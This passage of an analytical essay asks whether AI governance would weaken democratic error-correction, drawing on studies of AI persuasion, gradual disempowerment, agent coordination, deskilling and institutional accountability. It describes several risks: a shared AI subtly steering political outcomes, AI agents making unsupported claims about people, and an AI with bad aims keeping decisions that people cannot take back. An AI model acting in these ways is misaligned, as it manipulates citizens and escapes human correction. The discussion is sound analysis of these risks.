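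Although these conversations shifted opinions, the American ones seldom changed how people planned to vote, and participants in all three countries knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). But an adviser might affect an outcome without changing minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults and found that a short conversation raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An AI that encouraged only the pool's supporters to attend the budget meeting could therefore change the result without changing anyone's opinion of the pool.

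Who could do this depends on access to an audience as well as the quality of the model. In the *Science* experiments, a small, freely available model became at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o after researchers added a second model to pick its most promising replies. A local campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot, but it would still have to get people to talk to it. Both teams led by Hackenburg paid their participants and see getting people's attention as a major obstacle outside the laboratory. The company behind an AI that residents already consult every day doesn't face that obstacle.

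A chatbot could use much the same argument across the whole town, because giving it personal information about a listener added less than one point to its persuasive effect. By contrast, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI had trained them were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The developer makes these training decisions, and users can't easily see them.

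Fair access would not solve this problem. In their study of AI against expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides of a dispute could use the best AI, its supplier could favor one side by choosing which positions the AI would argue for. Rival campaigns' efforts may partly cancel out when they use different AIs, but nothing would offset a bias in a single AI that both sides consult.

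People do resist steering when they notice it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Crude interference can be easy to notice. The chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after a change to its instructions, as the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han recall in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But someone who wanted the pool to close could have the AI mention the flood wall's problems more often than the pool's benefits, which would be much harder to notice.

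### What lasting groups do for a democracy

Farrell and Han are mainly concerned that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on a picture of disinterested individuals reasoning their way to the best answer. The jury theorem similarly treats voters as separate instruments for detecting the truth. Farrell and Han argue that people form most of their political views in groups and take part in politics because they are attached to a group or a cause.

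A "public", in a sense drawn from the philosopher John Dewey, is a group of people who share a problem, recognise that they share it and act together to solve it. A public depends on feedback, in which members change what the group wants and working in the group changes what they consider to be in their own interest. This feedback takes time and repeated contact, so a citizens' assembly that meets once and disbands cannot replace a public.

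One example is the design of an algorithm to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but later had to include patients and donor families, who had different ideas of fairness. Agreement took ten years, and not everyone liked the result, though most participants could accept it. An AI that had read everyone's opinions might have proposed a similar formula in an afternoon. But the participants would not have spent years learning what the others could accept, and they might have been more willing to abandon the formula when it went against them.

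Their other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, Islamic centres, childcare workers and rural organisers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the coalition's progressive Christians were angry, but many of its Muslim and rural members supported the ruling. The coalition could easily have broken up, but its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday and were used to negotiating between their groups. It stayed together, and the following year it helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

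Farrell and Han fear that AI could weaken such ties by making it cheap to send each voter a separate appeal. A campaign might win an election this way, but its supporters would have no experience settling disagreements with one another. A shared adviser could have a similar effect in the town. If it worked out a fair budget for everyone, the swimmer would never have to learn why his neighbour's cellar mattered to her. Democracies also need losers who accept defeat because they expect a fair chance next time, and Farrell and Han think people learn this by bargaining with the same opponents over many years.

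Two successful examples can't show how often lasting groups work this well. Farrell and Han acknowledge that many such groups have become hollow, and that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis gain power. They also think AI might strengthen some groups by helping members find common ground. They treat AI's effect on publics as an open research question.

Their argument seems to conflict with the jury theorem, because members of a close group share beliefs and therefore mistakes. But the conflict is smaller when there are several groups with their own sources of information. If the town had five equal groups that each voted as a bloc, and each bloc were right 80% of the time independently of the others, the majority would be right 94% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI. If each bloc were right only 75% of the time, the town would do about as well as the AI. If all five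 groups asked the same AI before their Monday meetings, the town would have only one opinion about the wall, even though the groups and their loyalties remained.

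## Whether people could still object, correct and take back control

If residents of the imaginary town noticed that an AI was wrong about the flood wall, they would still need some way to make the council listen and someone who knew how to write a better budget. The argument's third premise, that people will lose the means to notice and correct errors, therefore depends on people's power and skill as well as the information they have.

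### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, even if no AI tries to take power.

They start from the fact that people influence institutions in two ways. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other comes from doing the work that institutions need, and it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. A coffee company needs farmers, drivers and baristas, and customers who earn enough to buy a cup. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Institutions that depend on people have to keep them alive and fairly cooperative, even when the people in charge care little about them.

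Earlier machines took over single tasks, and people could move to others. AI may replace human thinking in nearly every job, even if nobody plans it. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to a faster firm that doesn't. Young people stop training for work they expect to disappear, so employers have fewer skilled people to choose from and more reason to automate.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out, because it needed followers to spread it. If AIs write, select and pass on most ideas, a harmful one could spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example: Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour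 in chatbots from other companies.

### A government that no longer needs taxpayers

Taxation is the clearest example of how a state could stop depending on its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they relied on them for money and soldiers. Even autocrats needed educated workers, and in South Korea and Taiwan investment in schooling helped lead to democracy about two generations later. A "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue, needs its citizens less. It can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and people who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics.

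Suppose taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue and a third of workers strike against an unjust law. While the strike lasts, the government loses 20% of its revenue, and the trains stop. If AI does most of the work instead, and taxes on wages supply only 6% of revenue, the same strike costs the government 2% of its revenue, and the trains keep running. The strikers can still vote, but the government can wait for them to give up.

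The government might replace lost wages with a payment to every citizen. People could then live well, but they would depend on the government more than it depended on them. A strike would no longer cut off the government's income, and the government could stop the strikers' payments.

Each loss of influence would make the others more likely. AI companies would pay much of the tax, so ministers would have good reason to listen to them. The companies could use their wealth to lobby for looser rules and advertise the benefits of automation, and both would make them richer. If protests followed, automated police would carry out orders that human officers might have refused.

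Oil states are an imperfect comparison for a state run by AI. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it already had strong parties, courts and unions. Established democracies might therefore resist longer than the comparison suggests. But Norway still needs people to run its ministries and oil fields, whereas a state run by AI would not.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a mechanism but don't measure how far it has gone. They propose tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AIs make, and the complexity of legislation. They report that American workers' share of national income had stayed near 60% for over a century, which suggests that little had changed by the time they wrote.

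### Whether aligned advisers would warn people in time

Some critics doubt that people would let this happen if their AIs were aligned. In an online discussion of the paper, one argued that anyone could ask an AI whether a plan would cost them their influence. Shareholders, directors and ministers all want to keep their power, the critic said, so each would reject a plan that took it away, without needing to coordinate. The critic saw nothing wrong with AIs making the decisions as long as people still decided how to spend the profits.

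A defender of the paper replied by imagining two rival teams of people and AIs. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible within a week. The other adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. If that condition makes the second team even slightly less powerful, the first team will win, and its people will no longer be in control.

The critic answered that an aligned AI could compete just as hard and still let its users decide what to use the power for. Making sure the AI was aligned might delay a team by a month, but only once. If the critic is right, the cautious team stays a month behind. If caution instead reduces the team's relative strength by 1% every week, it will have 59% of its rival's strength after one year and 35% after two.

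Even if the critic is right about the cost, the protection described in the argument mostly covers people who already have power. The critic claimed only that some humans would stay in control, and conceded that this shouldn't reassure a typical person. A minister whose AI warns of a bad plan can block the plan. A resident of the town could get the same warning in time, but the council could ignore her if she has nothing it needs.

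### Whether people could lose power and still live well

Another objection accepts that people will lose power but denies that this must make them worse off. European aristocrats lost influence as industry grew, yet they didn't necessarily become poorer, and many other people gained. Similarly, people might live off land, shares and savings as pensioners do. The law protects each of us from the far greater combined strength of everyone else, and it might protect humans from AIs too. The writer who made this comparison added that AIs may have interests that also deserve weight.

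People could grow richer and still lose power. Suppose people and AI-run companies start with equal wealth, and people's wealth grows 5% a year while the companies' grows 10%. After 30 years people are more than four times as rich, but their share of the total has fallen from 50% to 20%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. The example assumes that the companies' wealth doesn't belong to people, but critics expect people to own the companies and use AI to invest as skilfully as anyone.

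Wealth without power is also less secure. Unlike a worker who loses her savings, a pensioner who loses her pension may have no wage to fall back on. She relies on courts and police to enforce her claims, and in this future AIs would run both. The aristocrats lost power to other humans, who also needed food and clean air, whereas AIs could compete with people for land and energy and make both unaffordable.

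The comparison with aristocrats is a reason to think that losing the means of correction might not be so bad. But it is not an objection to the third premise, because it doesn't suggest that people would keep those means.

### Giving everyone an AI representative

Jan Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AIs that would bargain on behalf of individual people, which might help ordinary people keep some influence. But Kulveit has since argued that these representatives would not be enough, because companies and governments would have AIs too.

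Today a person who sues a large company faces a better legal team, but the company can't be much smarter than its cleverest employee, and it struggles to get thousands of employees to work together. AI would remove both limits. The company could buy far more computing power than its opponent, and its AIs could share everything they learned and follow one plan. Personal AIs would be harder to coordinate because they would serve people who want different things. Kulveit thinks personal AIs would still help a little, but that people would also need something like a state whose purpose was to keep its citizens powerful. He calls this his best guess, and notes that researchers know little about how AIs of unequal ability bargain.

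Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested part of this argument in *Worse Together*. They gave AI agents tasks in which users' requests competed for something scarce, such as a computing budget, places in a software release or appointments at a full clinic. One agent served everyone in some runs, while in others each user had a separate agent and the agents could message one another. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, one of five models in the study.

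| What the users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent followed the request about twice as often as a team of agents did.

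The agents failed in ways familiar from human committees. When the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group orders, someone nearly always messaged the agent placing the order about the special request, but that agent often completed the purchase before the message arrived. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about a person in more than half of these runs.

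Many of the failures were fixable. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents not to brush off urgent patients, to act on what other callers said and to book before ending the call, the success rate for separate agents rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In the computing task, adding a lead agent that told the others what mattered most also helped.

These results support Kulveit's claim that personal AIs coordinate badly, but not his claim that company AIs would beat them, because no company took part. They also don't show that people would do better without agents, because the comparison was only with one AI serving everyone.

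The fixes worked partly because the researchers could give every agent the same instructions. The town's council could do the same by requiring all residents' agents to rank flood repairs above swimming lessons. But then whoever wrote the ranking would be governing the town. Replacing the agents with one shared AI would avoid the squabbling but bring back the danger that everyone makes the same mistake.

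### What people can do after relying on AI

Residents who kept their power could still lose the knowledge to use it. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI already threatens courts, universities and the press in this way. They think such institutions can adapt because the people in them build up expertise, answer for their decisions and challenge one another. In their view, AI erodes that expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from their colleagues. All of this could happen while everyone kept their jobs. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are likely to destroy these institutions. Research on skills has tested only the claim that AI erodes expertise, and the results are mixed.

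Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. After that, doctors worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after.

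The doctors may have started to rely on the AI to spot adenomas. But the study was not randomised, and the second group of patients was slightly younger. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though other differences could still explain it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

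A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
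|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies are consistent if the loss of skill is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small decline.

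Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the kind of skill that experienced doctors could lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because people working without AI had made more errors and had to fix them.

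Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write everything averaged 39%. Four who kept asking it to find or check errors averaged 24%, the lowest of any group. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keener learners may have asked better questions.

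Two larger analyses of data from outside the laboratory are consistent with this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site. Users whose practice looked more reliant on AI tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to elite competitions that forbid AI. Such competitions may reward people who use AI to learn and screen out those who use it to avoid learning. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems it could solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

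The best-known study of essay writing is weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote. According to *PAUSE*, those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain networks, remembered less of their own text and felt less ownership of it. These effects seemed to linger when they wrote without ChatGPT. But only 18 people remained for the session that showed this, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) also urge a more conservative reading. Lower brain activity during a task doesn't show that someone has lost an ability, since skilled writers may need less effort too.

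None of these studies tested whether people can still write a budget, run a meeting or judge a policy after years of leaving such work to AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to test. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only on a small scale. Companies' records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but don't show what those people could do without it.

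How quickly an institution would decline depends partly on whether its staff have lost a skill or never learned it. Suppose the town has six officials who know how to write a budget, one of them retires every five years, and new recruits only approve AI drafts. After ten years, four of the six remain and could probably take over again with a little practice, as the Norwegian doctors did. After thirty years all six have gone, and although the office has as many staff as before, none of them has ever written a budget.

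### Whether checking decisions keeps the skill alive

The usual safeguard is to have people review what the AI proposes. A commenter on Nardo's essay about handing civilisation's decisions to AI argued that this would not preserve people's ability to make decisions. Reviewers practise judging someone else's solution, but they don't practise thinking up the options, choosing under pressure or carrying the choice through. People can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves, and reviewing does not provide that experience.

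On this account, AI would first take over the slow, expensive decisions that people learned the most from making. The decline in people's skill would also be hard to see, because an official who has written twenty budgets will ask sharp questions about an AI's draft, and a successor who has written none can learn to ask the same questions without being able to recognize a bad answer.

Yao (2026) similarly argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that even if AI carried out every task perfectly, somebody would still have to decide which tasks are worth doing, explain the results to those affected, and change course when people object. Yao calls the loss of these abilities "capacity dissolution" and distinguishes it from ordinary loss of skill. A nurse who no longer works out doses by hand has lost little if she can still notice that a dose looks wrong and has the authority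 to stop it. An agency has lost much more if applicants can't reach anyone who can explain its decisions, even if those decisions are correct.

Shen and Tamkin's results give the commenter's claim some support, because the programmers who relied on the assistant to do their checking learned least. But two others let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%, the highest score in the AI group. Two people are too few to prove much, though their scores suggest that active review might teach something, at least when reviewers have time and want to understand. Officials who had to approve a hundred AI drafts in a few days would not have the time, and they would have little incentive to understand what they were approving.

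The claim is also limited, because people can often judge work they could never do themselves. A patient can notice that a treatment has failed, and residents can tell that a flood wall has failed when their cellars flood. Reviewers need much more skill when mistakes take years to appear, as they do with many of a government's most important decisions.

### Taking decisions back

AI systems might themselves want to return decisions to people. Nardo expects AIs in charge of important decisions to be cautious at first, because they would know that they might not be aligned in every situation and would need time to learn what people value, partly by interviewing them. They could postpone large choices, such as whether to expand into space. A cautious AI might manage a dangerous period and then return the remaining decisions, because people would be more likely to accept the results as legitimate.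 It might also think human decision-makers are harder to attack, because a thief who steals an AI model can run copies of it to find out how to fool it, which isn't possible with a person.

This kind of handback would not let people correct the AI, because the AI would choose when it happened. An AI with bad aims would make the decisions that most needed reversing and would be the least willing to give them up. To correct it, people would have to be able to take decisions back without its consent. That would require legal authority, control of the machines, and enough of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

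To take back control, people would also need institutions that could still make the decisions. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that once an institution's human expertise falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than any sensible budget would cover. In Sahoo's simulation this happens within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. These dates depend on the model's assumptions and aren't a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible, because an office that has gone thirty years without human experts has no one left to train new ones.

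Yao thinks that keeping a few experts in reserve would not be enough, and that affected people, the officials they deal with and the wider public all need some of these abilities. They also need regular chances to use them, and using them has to make a difference. A right to refuse an AI's decision means little if anyone who uses it has to wait six months for a human to look at the case.

The town could meet part of this standard by having its officials write every fourth budget without AI and binding the council to adopt it. In the invented figures used earlier, today's council leaves four errors in a year and the residents' AIs leave three. Writing one budget in four by hand would raise the average from 3 errors a year to 3.25, a small increase to accept for keeping people who can take over. But suppose the AIs improve until they leave no errors, while the officials still leave four. The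 practice would then cause all of the town's errors, an average of one a year, and the council would find it hard to explain to residents with wet cellars why it was continuing.

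## How well existing human institutions govern

The fourth premise of the case for a downgrade is that existing institutions, despite their faults, still have ways to notice and correct errors. In the imaginary town, those ways are an elected council, a local newspaper, a court, and a few politicians competing for the council's seats. A fair comparison has to examine them as critically as it examines AI, starting with the voters.

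### What voters know and how they choose

Most citizens of large democracies know little about complicated political questions. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) attribute this to what the economist Anthony Downs called rational ignorance. A citizen who spends a month studying the tax code still has only one vote among millions, so her effort has almost no effect on the outcome. She has just as little reason to spend time weighing other people's arguments.

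Ignorant voters could still hold a government accountable by rewarding good results and punishing bad ones. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels doubt that voters manage even this, because voters often confuse a leader's performance with luck. In their most famous example, sharks killed four people on the New Jersey coast in the summer of 1916, and three quarters of the rooms in the shore resorts stood empty in high season. They estimate that the attacks reduced President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote that November by about 3 percentage points in the four shore counties.

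Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, looked at all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012. The president's party seemed to lose half a percentage point in the county where an attack happened, but that could easily be chance. They also made nearly 600 comparisons between coastal and inland counties in elections with no attack beforehand. In 32% of these comparisons, the difference was at least as large as in New Jersey.

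In *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018), Achen and Bartels reply that they never claimed shark attacks generally sway elections. They say the 1916 attacks mattered because they ruined a season's trade and people blamed Wilson for it. They add, correctly, that the many familiar differences between coastal and inland counties don't prove the sharks had no effect. But those differences make a 3-point gap weak evidence of one. Achen and Bartels have better evidence from droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century, for which voters usually punished the party in power. Fowler and Hall's critique does not address that finding.

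Voters who punish a government after a drought may be acting sensibly, since a disaster shows how well it prepared and responded. Fowler and Hall also cite studies in which voters as a whole respond sensibly to candidates' quality and to how well governments perform. Voters' short memory is a clearer fault. According to the Independent Institute's review of Achen and Bartels's book, voters give far too much weight to the economy just before an election, which tempts governments to time economic stimulus to the vote.

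Even a crude voting rule can remove bad governments. Suppose a town's residents vote out the council whenever cellars flood during its term, and never otherwise. A careful council has a 20% chance of a flood each term, and a careless one has an 80% chance. The rule unfairly removes some careful councils, but after two terms 64% of them are still in office, compared with 4% of careless ones. The rule fails when the damage comes long after the vote, for example if a council saves money by neglecting a wall that takes fifteen years to crack.

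### Whether people already live in echo chambers

Voters who know little depend on what others tell them. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The typical user got 50.4% of what they saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from opposing ones. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters from like-minded sources. But only about 7% of what the typical user saw was about politics.

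These figures are evidence of bubbles but not of echo chambers, because they don't show whether users distrusted the other side.

For three months around the 2020 presidential election, Nyhan and colleagues changed the Facebook feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the rest. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitude, including hostility to the other party, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Meta, Facebook's owner, took part in the research but could not block publication of the results.

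This is good evidence that a more varied feed won't quickly make people more moderate. It is weaker evidence that one-sided feeds are harmless, because the participants had already used Facebook for years. Nyhan and colleagues warn that adding like-minded posts might increase polarisation more than removing them reduces it.

A later experiment on X found a similar asymmetry. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events, but those who switched away from it did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after it was turned off. Neither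 switch affected partisan hostility.

*How social media creators shape mass politics*, a 2025 report of a field experiment, describes a similar effect in the other direction. Young American adults who had an incentive to follow progressive-minded video creators moved to the left. Nobody has tested whether AI advice has the same kind of lasting effect, but if it does, the town might not get its old range of opinions back even if it switched off its agents after ten years.

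Hostility between parties seems to respond more to the tone of posts than to their political balance. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that moved hostile political posts lower in people's X feeds. About 1,200 people used it for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Those who saw fewer posts that advocated violence or rejected cooperation felt warmer towards the opposing party, according to the University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026).

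The effect also appears over a longer period, but it is small. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. The new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. That gap has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change reversed about two and a half years of growth. The rankings had no detectable effect on what people knew about the news or on support for partisan violence.

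### What citizens can do with a weekend and good information

Voters' ignorance may come more from their situation than from their ability. People have more reason to think about an issue when they are one of 13 in a discussion than when they are one of millions of voters. "America in One Room", one of the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues compared with AI conversations, tested this by bringing 523 randomly selected registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters read briefings, argued in groups of about 13 and questioned experts. A control group of 844 people stayed at home and answered the same poll questions.

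*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) reports that Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of 47 proposals, with many people in each party at opposite ends of the scale. By the end of the deliberation, the party averages had moved closer together on 20 of those 26. Republicans moved by as much as 40 percentage points on the toughest immigration proposals, and Democrats moved by as much on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group hardly changed.

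Most of the change did not last. The table gives participants' average positions on the 26 proposals, where 0 is the most liberal and 10 the most conservative.

| Subject | Before the weekend | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |

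Only the shift on health care lasted almost in full, and the long-term effects on policy views seem to disappear when participants are compared with the control group. The weekend had a more lasting effect on voting. A year later, participants differed significantly from the control group in both how they intended to vote and how they voted, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater engagement with politics.

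The discussion seems to have been essential, because in earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. The pattern also held beyond Dallas. Across all four polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, which had between 393 and 962 participants, the spread of opinions on a typical proposal narrowed by 0.13 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

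The participants' views moved closer together, but well-briefed people can still agree on a mistake. The participants also had no budget to decide on and no power to pass one. "America in One Room" is therefore evidence of what citizens are capable of under conditions that the average council meeting lacks, including a random sample, a balanced briefing and people from different parts of the community. Organisers could hold more such events, perhaps with AI mediators to reduce the cost, but few governments now depend on them.

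### How elections, courts, newspapers and rivals correct errors

Institutions can do better than the people in them if they give someone a reason to look for mistakes. Suppose a town council has hidden an engineer's report that the flood wall is cracking. A journalist can gain readers by finding the report, and an opposition councillor can gain votes by demanding to know why it wasn't published. A resident whose house is at risk can ask a court to order repairs, and the judge isn't competing for a council seat. If all this fails, voters can replace the council with one that doesn't have to defend the old policy to protect its reputation.

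Each of these people can act without the council's permission, so the error stays hidden only if all of them fail. They don't need to be wise or impartial, and the opposition councillor, for example, may care nothing about the wall.

The economist Amartya Sen offered the best-known evidence that democratic accountability works. In *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier writings, he observed that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent country with regular elections, opposition parties and a fairly free press. In most famines, the country still has some food, but one group, such as farm labourers, can no longer afford it. A government can prevent mass deaths quite cheaply by giving that group paid work. During a severe drought in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1973, public works employed about five million people, and there was no famine.

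China had no such protection when disastrous farm policies caused a famine between 1958 and 1961. Sen put the deaths at close to 30 million. Local officials exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors, and no newspaper could contradict them. The leaders in Beijing believed the country had far more grain than it did, and they kept the policies in place for three years. Sen argued that a free press would have informed the leaders and that elections would have given them a motive to act, since rulers never starve.

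Critics of Sen's claim point to cases such as Malawi, where hunger killed hundreds of people, and perhaps thousands, in 2002, after eight years of multiparty elections. A defender of Sen could answer that Malawi was not a properly functioning democracy, but would need a reason other than the famine, or no case could ever count against the claim. Democracies also tend to be richer, and wealth prevents famine too. China has avoided famine since the early 1960s without competitive elections. The contrast between India and China is still striking, but it shows that a free press and elections help to stop famine, not that they are necessary.

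Sen recognised that his mechanism works less well against mild hunger that persists year after year, which doesn't make headlines or bring down governments as mass starvation does. Democracies are better at correcting errors that are sudden, visible and painful to people who can vote. They have been much slower to correct wrongs to people who could not vote, and such past moral errors are one reason some writers would rather let AI decide.

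### How many people still have these protections

Most of the world's people live under governments they cannot easily remove. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) finds that 74% live in autocracies and only 7% in liberal democracies, where courts and parliaments effectively restrain the government. It counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, compared with 88 and 91 a year earlier, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Twenty-one countries are so close to the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The report's figures come from V-Dem, a research project that combines ratings from thousands of scholars and other experts.

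By V-Dem's measure, the average person's level of democracy is back to where it was in 1978. The previous year's report put it at its 1985 level. V-Dem recalculates all its past scores every year, so the difference between the two reports does not necessarily mean that the world lost seven years of progress in one year. The measure also gives great weight to populous countries such as India. If every country counts equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level.

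For the fourth premise, it matters more which parts of democracy are declining. People are already losing some of the means of correction, before AI governs anything. Over the past decade, freedom of expression has deteriorated substantially in 44 countries and improved in 11. Parliaments' power to restrain governments has weakened in 21 countries and grown in four. In the United States, V-Dem's score for that power fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century, although the scores for elections held steady.

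Some countries have also recovered. Of the 18 that are now becoming more democratic, ten are reversing a recent decline, and Brazil made such a turn in 2023. But 44 countries are becoming less democratic, and Nord and colleagues describe Zambia's recovery as a warning of how fragile these reversals can be.

The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for Denmark than for Belarus. People who can't criticise their government or vote it out have less power to correct it, so they have less of that power to lose when an AI takes over a ministry. They may still lose some leverage, because an autocrat who uses machines as clerks and police needs less cooperation from people.

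### Good decisions on average and escape from the worst ones

A government can be good at preventing disasters and still govern poorly from day to day. India's death rate in ordinary years was higher than China's, and Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that the difference killed about as many people every eight years as China's famine had killed in total. India's press and elections had prevented a catastrophe like that famine, but its everyday failures may have killed more people over a few decades. Being able to undo the worst decisions is valuable, but it does not always matter more than the quality of all the others.

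To compare the two using invented figures, suppose ordinary mistakes cost the town $300,000 a year under the council and $100,000 under an AI. Each also has a small chance every year of adopting a disastrous policy that costs $2 million a year until someone reverses it. Such a policy lasts two years on average under the council, because residents get angry and vote, but 30 years under the AI, because nobody is left who can spot the disaster or has the power to end it.

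| Who governs | Chance of a disaster each year | Yearly cost of ordinary mistakes | Average yearly cost of disasters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council | 1% | $300,000 | $40,000 | $340,000 |
| AI | 1% | $100,000 | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| AI | 0.4% | $100,000 | $240,000 | $340,000 |
| AI | 0.1% | $100,000 | $60,000 | $160,000 |

If both are equally prone to disaster, the AI costs twice as much, although it does better in almost every year. It breaks even when its disasters are less than half as likely as the council's, and is clearly better when they are a tenth as likely. Making the AI easier to overrule would work as well as making it wiser. If residents could end its disasters after five years, the total would be $200,000 even at a 1% risk.

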